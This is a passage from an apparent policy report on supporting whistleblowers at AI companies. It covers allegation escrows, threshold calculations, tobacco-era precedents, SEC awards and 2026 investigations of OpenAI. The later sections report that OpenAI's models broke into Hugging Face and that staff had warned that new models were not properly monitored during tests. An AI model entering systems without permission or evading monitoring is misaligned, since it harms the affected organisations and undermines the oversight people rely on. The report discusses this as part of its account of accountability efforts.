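The US nonprofit Callisto put the idea into practice in 2015 with a service that universities offered to their students. In October 2023 it launched a national version, Callisto Vault, which is open to anyone with an active US university email address and doesn't need a university's cooperation. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) explain that the old model had been hard to expand because universities put their reputations ahead of supporting survivors.

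Suppose a graduate student wants to know whether a professor has assaulted anyone else. Callisto asks for the state where the assault happened, the student's contact details, and a unique identifier for the professor, such as a phone number or social media handle. Callisto's Vault encrypts the entry. If another person enters the same identifier, a "Legal Options Counselor" reviews the match and contacts each person separately. They can then meet, report together or do nothing. Callisto doesn't notify the university or the police.

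The counselor's review is important because, according to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, assailants often enter their own identifiers. Presumably they want to find out whether anyone has named them.

By the end of Callisto's third year, 10,506 people had visited its campus sites, according to its *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*. Users entered 30.1% of completed records into the matching system. Of the records entered since 2015, 10% had matched, and the match rate for the latest year was 15%. Callisto also reports a 15% match rate for the Vault's two-year pilot, so roughly six in seven entries had no match. The Vault had users on 477 campuses by spring 2025, according to Callisto's *YOU did this! SAAM 2025 Recap* (2025).

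Callisto also found that survivors who visited its campus sites were six times as likely to report to their school or the police as those who did not. But people who look up a reporting service are probably already thinking about reporting, so the service may explain only a small part of the difference.

### A report to Psst.org's Safe

Psst.org, one of the nonprofits that help AI whistleblowers with legal costs, runs the Safe, an escrow for workers' reports. Suppose the engineer with the bioweapon results visits it. Psst.org first warns visitors to leave if they are using a work device or network, because their employer may have logged the visit. The engineer then describes the concern in writing and chooses whether to keep the description sealed until another report matches it, send it to Psst.org's lawyers immediately, or store it privately as a dated record.

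The engineer chooses to wait for a match and tags the report with the company, the department and the type of concern. Psst.org's lawyers compare tags by hand. If the tags on a colleague's report look similar, a lawyer decrypts both reports to confirm the match and contacts each depositor separately to discuss legal options. Neither depositor learns who the other is or what they wrote, and the reports stay confidential until the depositors decide otherwise.

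Psst.org may then help take the story to a journalist who specializes in the subject, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Going to a journalist would be riskier for an American engineer than sending a matched report to a government agency. AIWI notes that the Safe doesn't take document dumps and that Psst.org may not suit cases involving classified information, which could exclude some staff working on military contracts.

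GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, writes that the matching can eliminate the problem of going first. Psst.org has not published the number of deposits or matches, so it is impossible to tell how often it does. As TIME points out, success depends on whether insiders trust the Safe enough to start depositing. If few do, there will be hardly any matches, however secure the escrow is.

Matching is also harder for Psst.org than for Callisto. Two phone numbers are either the same or different, but one engineer might tag the bioweapon results "AI safety" and another "biosecurity". Two reports tagged "AI safety" at the same company may also be unrelated. A lawyer can determine whether reports are related by reading them, perhaps with a technical expert's help. AIWI says that lawyers can consult such experts under privilege.

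### How many reports should it take?

Suppose five people, including the engineer, know about the bioweapon results, and an escrow releases reports once it holds three. If the engineer deposits, at least two of the other four must do so too. Let each of them deposit with probability *p*, independently of the others. Subtracting the chance that none of them deposits and the chance that exactly one does gives:

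*chance of release = 1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³*

If *p* is 0.5, this is 1 − 1/16 − 4/16 = 11/16, or about 69%. If *p* is 0.2, it is about 18%.

The table shows the results for other thresholds. The waiting times assume that all four colleagues eventually deposit, each after an average of ten months and with the same chance of doing so in any given week. The last column assumes, as in the earlier open letter example, that the company punishes one random person among those who reported, costing that person $1.2 million.

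| Reports needed | Chance of release if *p* = 0.5 | Chance of release if *p* = 0.2 | Average wait | Expected cost to each depositor after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 59% | 2.5 months | $600,000 |
| 3 | 69% | 18% | 5.8 months | $400,000 |
| 4 | 31% | 3% | 10.8 months | $300,000 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.2% | 20.8 months | $240,000 |

Each increase in the threshold adds less safety than the one before. Requiring three reports instead of two saves each depositor $200,000, while requiring five instead of four saves $60,000 and makes release very unlikely.

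A higher threshold might encourage more people to deposit reports, but the effect would have to be large. If the threshold rose from two to three, *p* would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.44 to keep the chance of release at 59%. Similarly, in Ayres and Unkovic's simulation, the share of otherwise silent victims who use the escrow would have to rise from 15% to about 36% to make up for a threshold of three, so they favor two.

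*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) argues that one or two supporters may not help much against a powerful accused party such as an employer, and that a threshold of 50 or more might be appropriate. A threshold that high could suit an objection to a military contract that hundreds of staff know about, but it would never release a report about a test whose results only five people have read.

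Their design lets depositors choose their own thresholds. If three matching reports have thresholds of 2, 3 and 5, the escrow releases none of them, because the person who chose 3 needs two others willing to be released in a group of three and has only one. If a fourth person deposits a matching report with a threshold of 3, the escrow releases the reports with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3 and keeps the one with a threshold of 5 sealed. Ayres and Unkovic worry that people would find such rules confusing and that cautious choices would lead to fewer investigations.

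The table shows the engineer's chances after depositing a report. The overall chance that the danger comes to light is lower, because the engineer might not deposit one. If all five people have a 20% chance of depositing, an escrow that needs three reports releases them only 6% of the time, and one that needs two releases them 26% of the time. If each person would have a 5% chance of reporting alone without an escrow, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of them did. If all five relied on the escrow instead, a threshold of three would make the danger much less likely to come to light.

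Letting people back out after a match lowers the chances further. If each colleague has a 50% chance of depositing but only 80% of depositors go ahead once matched, the chance that at least two colleagues join the engineer falls from 69% to 52%. Callisto and Psst.org both accept this reduction to leave depositors in control. That choice is probably right for Psst.org, because its depositors may need legal advice about the match before they can make a sensible decision.

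### What people infer from reports

These calculations treat *p* as fixed, but people decide whether to report partly by guessing what their colleagues will do and how the accused will react. Economists have modeled both.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, 2019) considers an insider who can report a manager's misconduct to an authority but can't prove it. The manager can threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes. If the authority intervenes only after a report, intervening shows that the insider has talked, so the threat can deter the insider from reporting. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the authority should sometimes intervene without a report and sometimes not act on one.

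Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the engineer has contacted an inspector. If inspectors visit only after a report, a visit raises that to 100%. If they visit half the teams with a report and a quarter of the teams without one, a visit raises it to only 33%. A manager who punished the engineer after a visit would then usually be punishing someone who had said nothing. The engineer also has less reason to stay silent, because silent engineers could be punished too. The model supports getting people to report first, then visiting more often while keeping the two visit rates in the same ratio.

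A field experiment supports the basic idea. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by phone. One version of the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint didn't prove that the worker had made one. With this version, reports of physical harassment rose by 290% and of sexual harassment by 271%, both from under 2% of workers. These increases are striking, even though answering a survey question is much easier than describing a dangerous model.

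An escrow hides reports completely until there is a match, then usually discloses to the recipient who made them. It would protect depositors better if the recipient were an inspector who also visited teams at random, because a visit then wouldn't reveal to the company that reports had matched.

Harry Pei and Bruno Strulovici question whether several accusations are as convincing as they look. In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, they model a potential offender who could commit several offenses, each with its own potential witness. Witnesses may face retaliation if the offender escapes conviction, and some have private reasons to accuse or protect the offender. Punishment is severe, and the court convicts if it thinks at least one offense probably took place.

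In this setting, a conviction takes more than one accusation, so an offender has a reason to stop at one offense. A real victim then infers that the other potential witness probably has nothing to report, and hesitates to be the only accuser. Someone who has seen nothing makes the opposite inference and is less afraid to make a false accusation. As a result, accusations are weak evidence of guilt, and offenses are common. Pei and Strulovici find that accusations become much more informative if the court judges each one separately, and that a lighter punishment can also help.

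The result is less of a worry for the bioweapon test, because all five people saw the same test data, so if one is alarmed, the others are more likely to be alarmed too. An escrow also prevents retaliation over reports that never match, as long as they stay secret. But it encourages wrongdoers to leave only one witness. A company that knew an escrow needed two reports could show its most worrying test results to fewer people.

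Ing-Haw Cheng and Alice Hsiaw (2022) study victims' decisions to report in *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era*. They assume that reporting is costly, that corroboration makes a report more effective, and that victims are unsure what has happened to others. Under these assumptions, victims who would all benefit from reporting together may stay silent because each doubts that the others will report.

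An escrow makes it much less harmful to guess wrong about whether others will come forward. Someone who expects no match may still not bother to deposit a report, so staff should hear about the escrow long before they have anything to report. Publishing the number of deposits would also help. Ayres and Unkovic suggest doing this on a fixed schedule and only for large organizations, because in a small department the accused might work out who made a new deposit.

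### Hiding reports from the holder

Users of an ordinary escrow must trust its staff not to read or leak reports. Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust. In Callisto's 2018 protocol, the depositor's computer and a server jointly turn the accused person's identifier into a random-looking code, without revealing the identifier to the server. Everyone who names the same person gets the same code, so matching codes in a separate database show that reports concern the same person without revealing who it is.

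The code also defines a straight line, and the point where the line crosses the vertical axis is the key to the reports. Each deposit contains one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one deposit doesn't reveal the key. Two points determine the line, so Callisto's counselor can then find the key and open both reports.

Arun and colleagues found two weaknesses in this protocol. The server learns who is depositing a report, and an assailant who gained access to it soon after an assault could guess what the report says. Someone who also broke into the database could find out how many reports named a particular person, without submitting a report that might expose their own identity.

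Their alternative splits each report among several independent organizations, preferably in different countries. The organizations compare reports through a joint calculation, without any of them seeing the contents. An attacker who controls almost half of them learns nothing about the report, the depositor or the accused. A majority can recover the names and text, but under the protocol they do so only once enough reports match.

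Depositors must register under their real identity, so a company that plants a fake report risks exposure when the reports are released. They should register well before they have anything to report, for example when they join the company, because registering the day after an incident would look suspicious. The organizations also file meaningless reports at random times to hide when real ones arrive. The design sometimes reveals that two sealed reports match, though Arun and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to exploit this. They built a working prototype, but not a service that employees can use.

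Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built prototypes for Psst.org with a similar purpose. The lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes a protocol that divides encrypted reports among independent servers, which release the pieces only when enough reports concern the same company and issue. Secure hardware would let depositors check that the server is running the right program.

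The lab also built ways for employees to prove that they work at a company without revealing their names. In one, the employee uses a work email account to send a coded message disguised as a grocery list. Another confirms that the employee is connecting from the company's network. Both use systems that the employer can monitor, which conflicts with Psst.org's advice to stay off work devices and networks. A third method, which checks for a verified work email on the employee's LinkedIn account, looks safer.

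Psst.org plans to replace its lawyers' manual matching with an automated system. Its co-founder Jennifer Gibson told TIME that the aim is for no one, including her, to see a report unless it matches another. She has sketched a version using a secure language model, which might also match a report that calls a test "AI safety" with one that calls the same test "biosecurity."

### When an escrow fails

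A sealed report may still breach an NDA, because the engineer has given confidential information to an outsider and a typical NDA makes no exception for outsiders who promise not to read it. Giving the report to a lawyer to get legal advice is much safer, which is why Psst.org treats anyone who asks for contact, now or after a match, as seeking legal advice. Its wording doesn't cover reports stored privately, so privilege may not protect them. It is also unclear whether a report still counts as a request for legal advice if software does the matching and a lawyer might never read it. Until there is a match, the engineer can describe the concern in general terms and leave out the test results.

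A court can order an escrow, as it can a defense fund, to hand over anything that isn't privileged, so an escrow without lawyers would have to rely on encryption. Even with encryption, some information may be readable. Psst.org's lawyers currently match reports by their tags, and an employer would learn a lot from a tag naming the company and a five-person department. A court could also order the engineer to produce any copy of the report they had kept.

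Small teams are a problem even if the escrow works perfectly, because anonymous reports about a test that only five people have read would cast suspicion on all five. A manager could also deposit a fake report to see whether it matches. If two reports are enough for a release, one fake would reveal that a real report exists, even if the manager never learns who wrote it. Requiring three would mean the manager had to plant two fakes to detect a single real report, which is a good reason to do so in some cases, despite the lower chance of release.

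An escrow can stop people from copying one another's sealed reports, but it can't stop them from repeating what they heard from coworkers or agreeing on a false story in advance. Before treating matched reports as corroboration, the reviewer should ask each depositor what they saw themselves and what they heard from others.

Finally, an escrow is a poor choice for an urgent danger. If the model's release is a week away and the engineer's colleagues deposit reports at the rate assumed in the table, there is only a 0.3% chance that two will do so in time. The engineer should ask for legal advice immediately instead of waiting for a match. An escrow could also let depositors set a deadline, after which an unmatched report would go to their lawyer. The engineer would then have to decide whether to report alone, but the warning would not stay sealed while the company released the model.

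## Officials who lift secrecy: the tobacco cases

An escrow can bring insiders together, but it leaves their confidentiality agreements in force. Officials can sometimes persuade a company to give up these agreements, or can compel testimony despite them. In the 1990s, a congressional subcommittee, a state attorney general and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all obtained information from people who had promised tobacco companies they would stay silent. Some of these people risked little by the time they spoke. Jeffrey Wigand, the most famous of them, had already lost his career, and the lawsuit against him ended only when the industry settled a much larger dispute.

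### What an official can do

The simplest step for an official is to ask the company to waive its contract, which means giving up the right to enforce it. The company can refuse, so the official needs some way to make refusal embarrassing. A waiver removes the threat of a contract suit, but it may cover only one hearing, and it doesn't stop the company from firing someone who still works there.

A subpoena is an order to testify or hand over documents. US courts are generally unwilling to punish people for truthful testimony that the law required, and many NDAs make an exception for it, though they often require the insider to warn the company first so that it can object. An insider who wants to talk can have a lawyer ask investigators for a "friendly" subpoena. The subpoena protects only the insider's answers to the investigators' questions, so it does not excuse an earlier conversation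 with a reporter or the copying of documents.

Officials can also subpoena the company. This may be the safest route for the engineer with the bioweapon results. The engineer confidentially tells California's Attorney General that the test exists. The Attorney General then demands the results, so the engineer never has to copy anything. A demand for every biological evaluation from the past year would hide the tip much better than a demand for one test.

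In a deposition, lawyers, usually from both sides, question a witness under oath before trial. Relevant answers generally have the same immunity from libel suits as court filings. But the company's lawyers can spend hours attacking the witness's honesty, and a court may seal the transcript, so the public may never learn what the witness said.

A state that sues the company can use subpoenas and depositions, and it can refuse to settle until the company drops its claims against a witness. But its lawyers represent the state, and they may settle without asking for anything on the witness's behalf.

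All of these steps mainly reduce the risk of a lawsuit, which is a small part of what a current employee stands to lose. Suppose the company in the invented example grants a complete waiver and the engineer testifies by name. The waiver removes the $80,000 that the risk of a lawsuit added to the expected cost, but the company now knows who spoke, so the engineer still faces an expected cost of $1.12 million. Speaking without a waiver, with a 60% chance of being identified, would have an expected cost of $720,000. Publicity might deter the company from retaliating, but it would have to lower the expected cost by $400,000 to make up the difference. A former employee who has sold the shares and changed fields has little to fear except a lawsuit, so a waiver removes most of the risk.

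### Two scientists released together

Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele studied nicotine for Philip Morris in Richmond, Virginia, in the early 1980s. Their rats learned to press a lever to give themselves nicotine, a standard sign that a drug may be addictive. A journal accepted their paper in 1983, but the company made them withdraw it, and in 1984 it closed their laboratory. Their confidentiality agreements had no end date, and when they tried to publish again after leaving, the company objected and they gave up.

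Ten years later, a House subcommittee under Representative Henry Waxman investigated the industry. At the end of March 1994, Waxman revealed that Philip Morris had blocked the paper. On 14 April, the heads of seven tobacco companies told the subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The subcommittee asked Philip Morris to release the two scientists, and the company agreed. The scientists testified together on 28 April.

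This is the clearest example of a company waiving secrecy at an official's request, but it was an easy case. The main finding was already public, so Philip Morris gave up little by agreeing, and refusing would have looked like an admission. DeNoble and Mele had long since found work outside the industry. Because they had run the experiments together, each could confirm the other's account, though the subcommittee could presumably have had just one released from secrecy. The paper probably did more for their credibility than the fact that there were two of them.

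The subcommittee's help also depended on which party controlled the House. Republicans won a majority that November, and Thomas Bliley, whose district included part of Richmond, became chair of the parent committee and did not continue the investigation. A Philip Morris scientist who waited until 1995 to come forward would have had to ask another official.

### A paralegal's documents

Merrell Williams had no release from secrecy. He was a paralegal at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, that represented another cigarette maker, Brown & Williamson. From 1988 to 1992 he sorted the company's internal papers for use in lawsuits and secretly copied about 4,000 pages. In one memo from 1963, Brown & Williamson's general counsel had written that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

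In 1993 Williams, who had heart disease, returned a set of the documents through a lawyer and sought compensation, blaming smoking and the stress of the job. The law firm sued him, and a Kentucky judge ordered him not to disclose what he had read. In 1994 he gave copies to Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer preparing the state's lawsuit against the industry. Scruggs and the state's attorney general, Mike Moore, passed them to Waxman. Newspapers began to publish extracts in May, and an anonymous sender mailed a set to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. The university put the documents online in 1995, after California's courts refused to order their return.

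Brown & Williamson also subpoenaed Waxman and another member of Congress to try to get the papers back. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the attempt in *Brown & Williamson v. Williams* (1995). The Constitution protects members of Congress from being questioned elsewhere about their legislative work, and the court held that this protection covered the documents. The ruling did not help Williams, who was still subject to the Kentucky order. An official may therefore be free to receive and use a document even if the insider had no right to hand it over.

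Scruggs also helped Williams buy a house and find work. Williams needed the help, but it let the company portray him as a thief paid by its opponents. A defense fund could avoid some of this criticism by paying bills directly and having no stake in the lawsuit.

Suing was also a better way for a state to get documents than relying on an insider to copy them. Minnesota sued the industry in 1994 and forced it to hand over more than 30 million pages before settling in 1998. Williams's papers still mattered because they came out early and showed the states what to look for.

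### Jeffrey Wigand between two courts

Jeffrey Wigand was Brown & Williamson's head of research from 1989 until March 1993, when the company fired him. His severance package included health insurance that his family badly needed because one of his daughters had a serious medical condition. Later that year the company sued him, alleging that he had broken his confidentiality agreement by discussing the severance terms with a former colleague, and it threatened to cut off the benefits. He signed a stricter agreement that bound him for life.

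Wigand nevertheless began advising the FDA confidentially in 1994, and in August 1995 he recorded an interview with the CBS program *60 Minutes*. CBS's lawyers then warned that Brown & Williamson could sue the network for **tortious interference**, or wrongfully causing someone to break a contract. The claim was dangerous because it could succeed even if the interview was true. CBS had indemnified Wigand against libel, but the truth would have protected him from a libel claim anyway. In November the network broadcast a version without the interview.

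CBS had other reasons for caution. Its owners were selling the company, and a huge lawsuit could have disrupted the sale. Its chairman's family also controlled a tobacco company, Lorillard. The protection an insider gets from a news organization therefore depends partly on the organization's business interests, which may change after the interview.

The *New York Daily News* obtained a transcript and published parts of it on 17 November. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand in Kentucky four days later, and a judge there ordered him not to disclose the company's confidential information. But Mississippi had sued the tobacco industry in May 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Its lawyers wanted Wigand's testimony, and a Mississippi court let them take it. He flew there and gave a deposition on 29 November. He knew that the Kentucky court might hold him in contempt when he returned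 home, but it never jailed him.

It was unclear at the time which court would prevail, and the US Supreme Court partly settled the question in *Baker v. General Motors* (1998). Ronald Elwell, a former General Motors engineer, had agreed to a Michigan court order that barred him from testifying against the company. The family of a woman killed in a vehicle fire wanted him to testify in Missouri. The Supreme Court held that the Michigan order could not stop a Missouri court from hearing him, since the family had not been a party to the Michigan case. A company therefore can't silence a witness everywhere with an order from one friendly state. The ruling covers only testimony in court, so it would not help an engineer who posts the same facts online.

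The Mississippi deposition was under seal, but *The Wall Street Journal* obtained it and published its contents on 26 January 1996. Wigand had testified that the company's chief executive had lied to Congress about his beliefs on nicotine. CBS broadcast the full interview on 4 February. By then the company's investigators had compiled a 500-page dossier attacking Wigand's character, which no subpoena or waiver could have prevented. The *Journal* examined the dossier and found little support for many of its serious allegations.

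Scruggs arranged free lawyers for Wigand and represented him personally, while also representing Mississippi. This gave Wigand far better representation than he could have afforded. It also created the same kind of conflict of interest as when a fund brings its own lawsuits, because Scruggs needed Wigand's testimony to help the state win and would earn a fee if it did. A lawyer with no interest in the state's case might have told Wigand to wait for the Kentucky order to be lifted.

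The states' bargaining power ended the lawsuit. In June 1997 the industry reached a proposed $368 billion settlement with attorneys general, and Moore insisted that Brown & Williamson drop its case against Wigand as part of the deal. Congress never passed the legislation that the settlement required, but the company dropped the case anyway, after Wigand had been a defendant for nineteen months. The state could not undo his other losses. His marriage had ended, and his income had fallen from about $300,000 a year at Brown & Williamson to about a tenth of that as a schoolteacher.

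### Three statements to the FDA

In 1995 the FDA proposed to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug. To do so, it had to show that manufacturers intended nicotine to affect the body. In March 1996 it released statements from three former Philip Morris employees, William Farone, Ian Uydess and Jerome Rivers, who described how closely the company monitored or controlled nicotine.

The three former Philip Morris employees made a strong group because they had done different jobs. Farone had directed applied research, Uydess had been a scientist, and Rivers had managed shifts in a factory. The company could not plausibly say that all three had misunderstood the same experiment. It disputed their accounts but apparently did not sue them.

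The FDA had no power to cancel the three men's agreements with Philip Morris. It helped by collecting their statements and publishing them together, so none of the men had to appear alone. Suing the men would also have given the company's critics a chance to demand more internal documents, when several states were already suing the company. It is hard to say which of these considerations mattered most. The statements helped the FDA justify a final rule that August, but the Supreme Court struck the rule down in 2000, and Congress did not give the agency authority over tobacco until 2009.

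### Numbers, documents or a powerful litigant

In the tobacco cases, a powerful litigant seems to have done the most to remove legal risk. Mississippi could make Brown & Williamson drop its suit against Wigand because the company wanted a settlement. Wigand was alone, but supportive colleagues could not have done this, however many he had. The litigant also has to remember to protect the witness when it settles. An insider's lawyer should ask early for a commitment to do so, ideally in writing, although a state may be reluctant to give one because the company could then claim that the testimony had been bought.

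Documents helped almost everyone except the person who took them. Waxman could show that Philip Morris had suppressed DeNoble and Mele's paper before either man testified. Williams's papers made it harder to dismiss Wigand as a bitter former executive, but Williams was sued and put under a court order over them. The lesson for an engineer is to remember exactly what a document is called and where the company keeps it, and to let an official demand it instead of taking it.

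Numbers mattered least for legal protection. They improved credibility, particularly for the three FDA witnesses, and may have made retaliation look worse.

Officials and plaintiffs' lawyers did almost all of the coordinating. DeNoble and Mele had worked together and tried to publish together, but a subcommittee obtained their release. Williams and Wigand both exposed Brown & Williamson without planning it together. The FDA gathered its three witnesses. Officials and lawyers could approach one insider after another without asking any of them to recruit a colleague, but they also chose whom to help and when. Mississippi protected Wigand because his evidence was useful in a case worth billions of dollars. An insider with an equally serious warning but no such case would probably have received much less help.

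### The state's case against OpenAI

California's dispute with OpenAI now resembles Mississippi's with the tobacco industry. California opened an investigation in September 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena seeks more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

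In November, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Mississippi also used public nuisance law in its tobacco suit. That law covers conduct that unreasonably harms the public as a whole.

The lawsuit gives the state a reason to seek out insiders and the power to question them under oath, though the subpoena to OpenAI does not free any particular employee to speak. SB 53 also lets OpenAI's safety staff take a catastrophic-risk warning to Bonta's office, which is now suing the company. Wigand had no comparable statute. The engineer can still expect the state to value evidence for its case more than a warning about something else.

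Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the Federal Trade Commission has also opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Private plaintiffs can obtain depositions as well. In October 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit about a 52-page memo criticizing Sam Altman. He had prepared it for members of the board and had kept quiet about it for almost two years.

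LASST, the nonprofit behind one of the AI legal defense funds, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face break-in. It wants a court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). If LASST paid to defend an OpenAI employee whose testimony it needed, OpenAI would surely raise the same objection that Brown & Williamson raised about Scruggs and Williams.

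### Letters from Congress

On 29 October 2026 twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Constantin (2026) reports that they asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The letter contained eleven sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

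A promise not to fire people would help current staff more than a waiver would, because it addresses more of what they could expect to lose by disclosing. But an insider could rely on it only if OpenAI made it binding and defined safety information clearly.

The Democrats were in the minority, so they could ask questions but could not issue a subpoena. The same limit had applied earlier, in August, when Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about security lapses. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they sent OpenAI 23 questions and wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, which only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange. Both companies replied, but neither provided the transparency the lawmakers had requested, according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency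 About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

The October letter says two OpenAI employees had reportedly warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Constantin notes that OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention those warnings. A subpoena for all internal warnings about monitoring would have made this omission much riskier for the company. The lawmakers learned of the warnings from *The New York Times*, so they still depended on someone telling a reporter.

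### Former staff as witnesses

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has more power than Casar because he chairs a subcommittee. He began investigating OpenAI in September, Axios reported, and held a hearing on 30 September. He said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, appeared at the hearing.

In his opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo said that he had resigned partly to speak more freely. The statement contained forecasts, policy proposals and facts that were mostly already public. To show how much OpenAI's researchers now rely on AI models, he quoted a published statement by Dan Selsam, one of the researchers. He also complained that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had only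 six days on the premises. Kokotajlo left in 2024, so he could not fill that gap from his own experience, but a current employee might be able to.

Five days later he testified to the New York City Council with Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. Coxon had left only in September and appeared at the request of the council's Speaker, Julie Menin, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The former insiders warned that people could lose control of AI, while representatives of four companies could not say how large the risk was, according to Gioino's *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (2026). The hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, which suggests that it suited airing opinions better than examining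 one company's records.

Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reports that SpaceXAI responded to the council's subpoena but was not expected to send anyone to the hearing. Menin encouraged current and former employees to come forward, publicly or in confidence. New York's whistleblower law covers testimony to an elected local body, but public testimony would fall outside the federal trade-secret immunity. SB 53 does not name city councils. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco would therefore do better to write to Bonta than to testify in New York.

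### Has an AI company waived an NDA for an official?

In 1994, Philip Morris waived an NDA at an official's request. No AI company is publicly known to have done the same. OpenAI and Google relaxed their non-disparagement terms under pressure from the press and staff. The closest case came in July 2024, when five senators asked OpenAI to commit to not enforcing its non-disparagement agreements, but the company could answer that it had already released people from them. Neither the relaxed terms nor the senators' request covered confidential information.

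Officials may not have asked for a waiver. The former staff who testified in autumn 2026 mostly offered opinions and public facts, which they could share without being released from an NDA. Committees also have less need for a waiver when they can issue a subpoena. But a waiver is quicker, and it can cover the private conversations in which staff and investigators work out what to ask.

A useful request would cover everyone who worked on a named subject, such as the monitoring of models before the Hugging Face break-in, so that nobody would have to identify themselves to be released. It would cover talks with committee staff as well as public testimony, and ask for a promise not to retaliate. OpenAI's policy already affirms the right to report to government agencies, so Altman would find it awkward to refuse such a request at a public hearing. Hawley could send it to him in writing now, without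 waiting for him to accept an invitation.

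## Rewards and shared tips in finance

A waiver lets an insider talk but doesn't replace a lost salary or lost shares. US financial regulators can pay whistleblowers, and since 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has given them a share of the money it collects from people and companies that break securities law.

The engineer with the bioweapon results could use this program only if the company had also deceived investors. Suppose the company tells investors while raising money that it never releases a model that fails its biological safety tests. If it releases this model and keeps making that claim, the test results are evidence of securities fraud, even if the release itself is legal.

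### From tip to award

An engineer starts by sending the SEC a written tip. People can submit one "alone or jointly with others", according to the SEC rules that the law firm Cooley reproduces, but a company or other organization can't be a whistleblower. To stay anonymous, the engineer needs a lawyer, who must give the SEC the lawyer's own name and contact details, according to the rule published by FindLaw. The engineer must reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays an award, though the employer may never learn it.

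To qualify for an SEC award, an engineer must volunteer original information before investigators ask for it. The SEC must then bring a successful enforcement action that results in more than $1 million in penalties and repayments. It posts a notice of each such case online, and whistleblowers then have 90 days to claim an award. These steps often take years.

An award is 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects, which may be much less than it orders a company to pay. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and saved investigators a lot of time. That person won an award but received no payment because the SEC had collected nothing.

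Most tips don't lead to an award. The SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, although two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. It granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275 in final orders, so about one in seven of those claimants succeeded.

The latest figures, for the year ending September 2026, come from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*.

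| Fiscal year | Awards to individuals | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The averages are misleading because a few people receive most of the money. In April 2026 one whistleblower won more than $50 million for early information about a company that had misled investors about one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). Wang found that three people had received nearly 90% of the money awarded by August, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. The agency that regulates derivatives awarded more than $11 million to 14 people in November under a similar program, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11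 Million for Tips* (2026).

### Dividing one award

If several people help with the same case, the SEC sets a percentage for each of them. The percentages must add up to between 10% and 30%, according to eCFR's *§ 240.21F-5 Amount of award*, part of the government's online code of regulations. Suppose three employees of an AI company send separate tips, and the SEC orders the company to pay $40 million but collects only $30 million. The three can receive between $3 million and $9 million in total. The SEC decides on 24%, or $7.2 million, and divides it like this:

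| Informant | Contribution | Percentage | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Sent the tip that started the investigation | 14% | $4.2 million |
| Engineer | Explained the test data and identified witnesses | 7% | $2.1 million |
| Manager | Knew for two years, then reported after hearing of the investigation | 3% | $0.9 million |

If each has a lawyer who takes a third, they keep $2.8 million, $1.4 million and $600,000.

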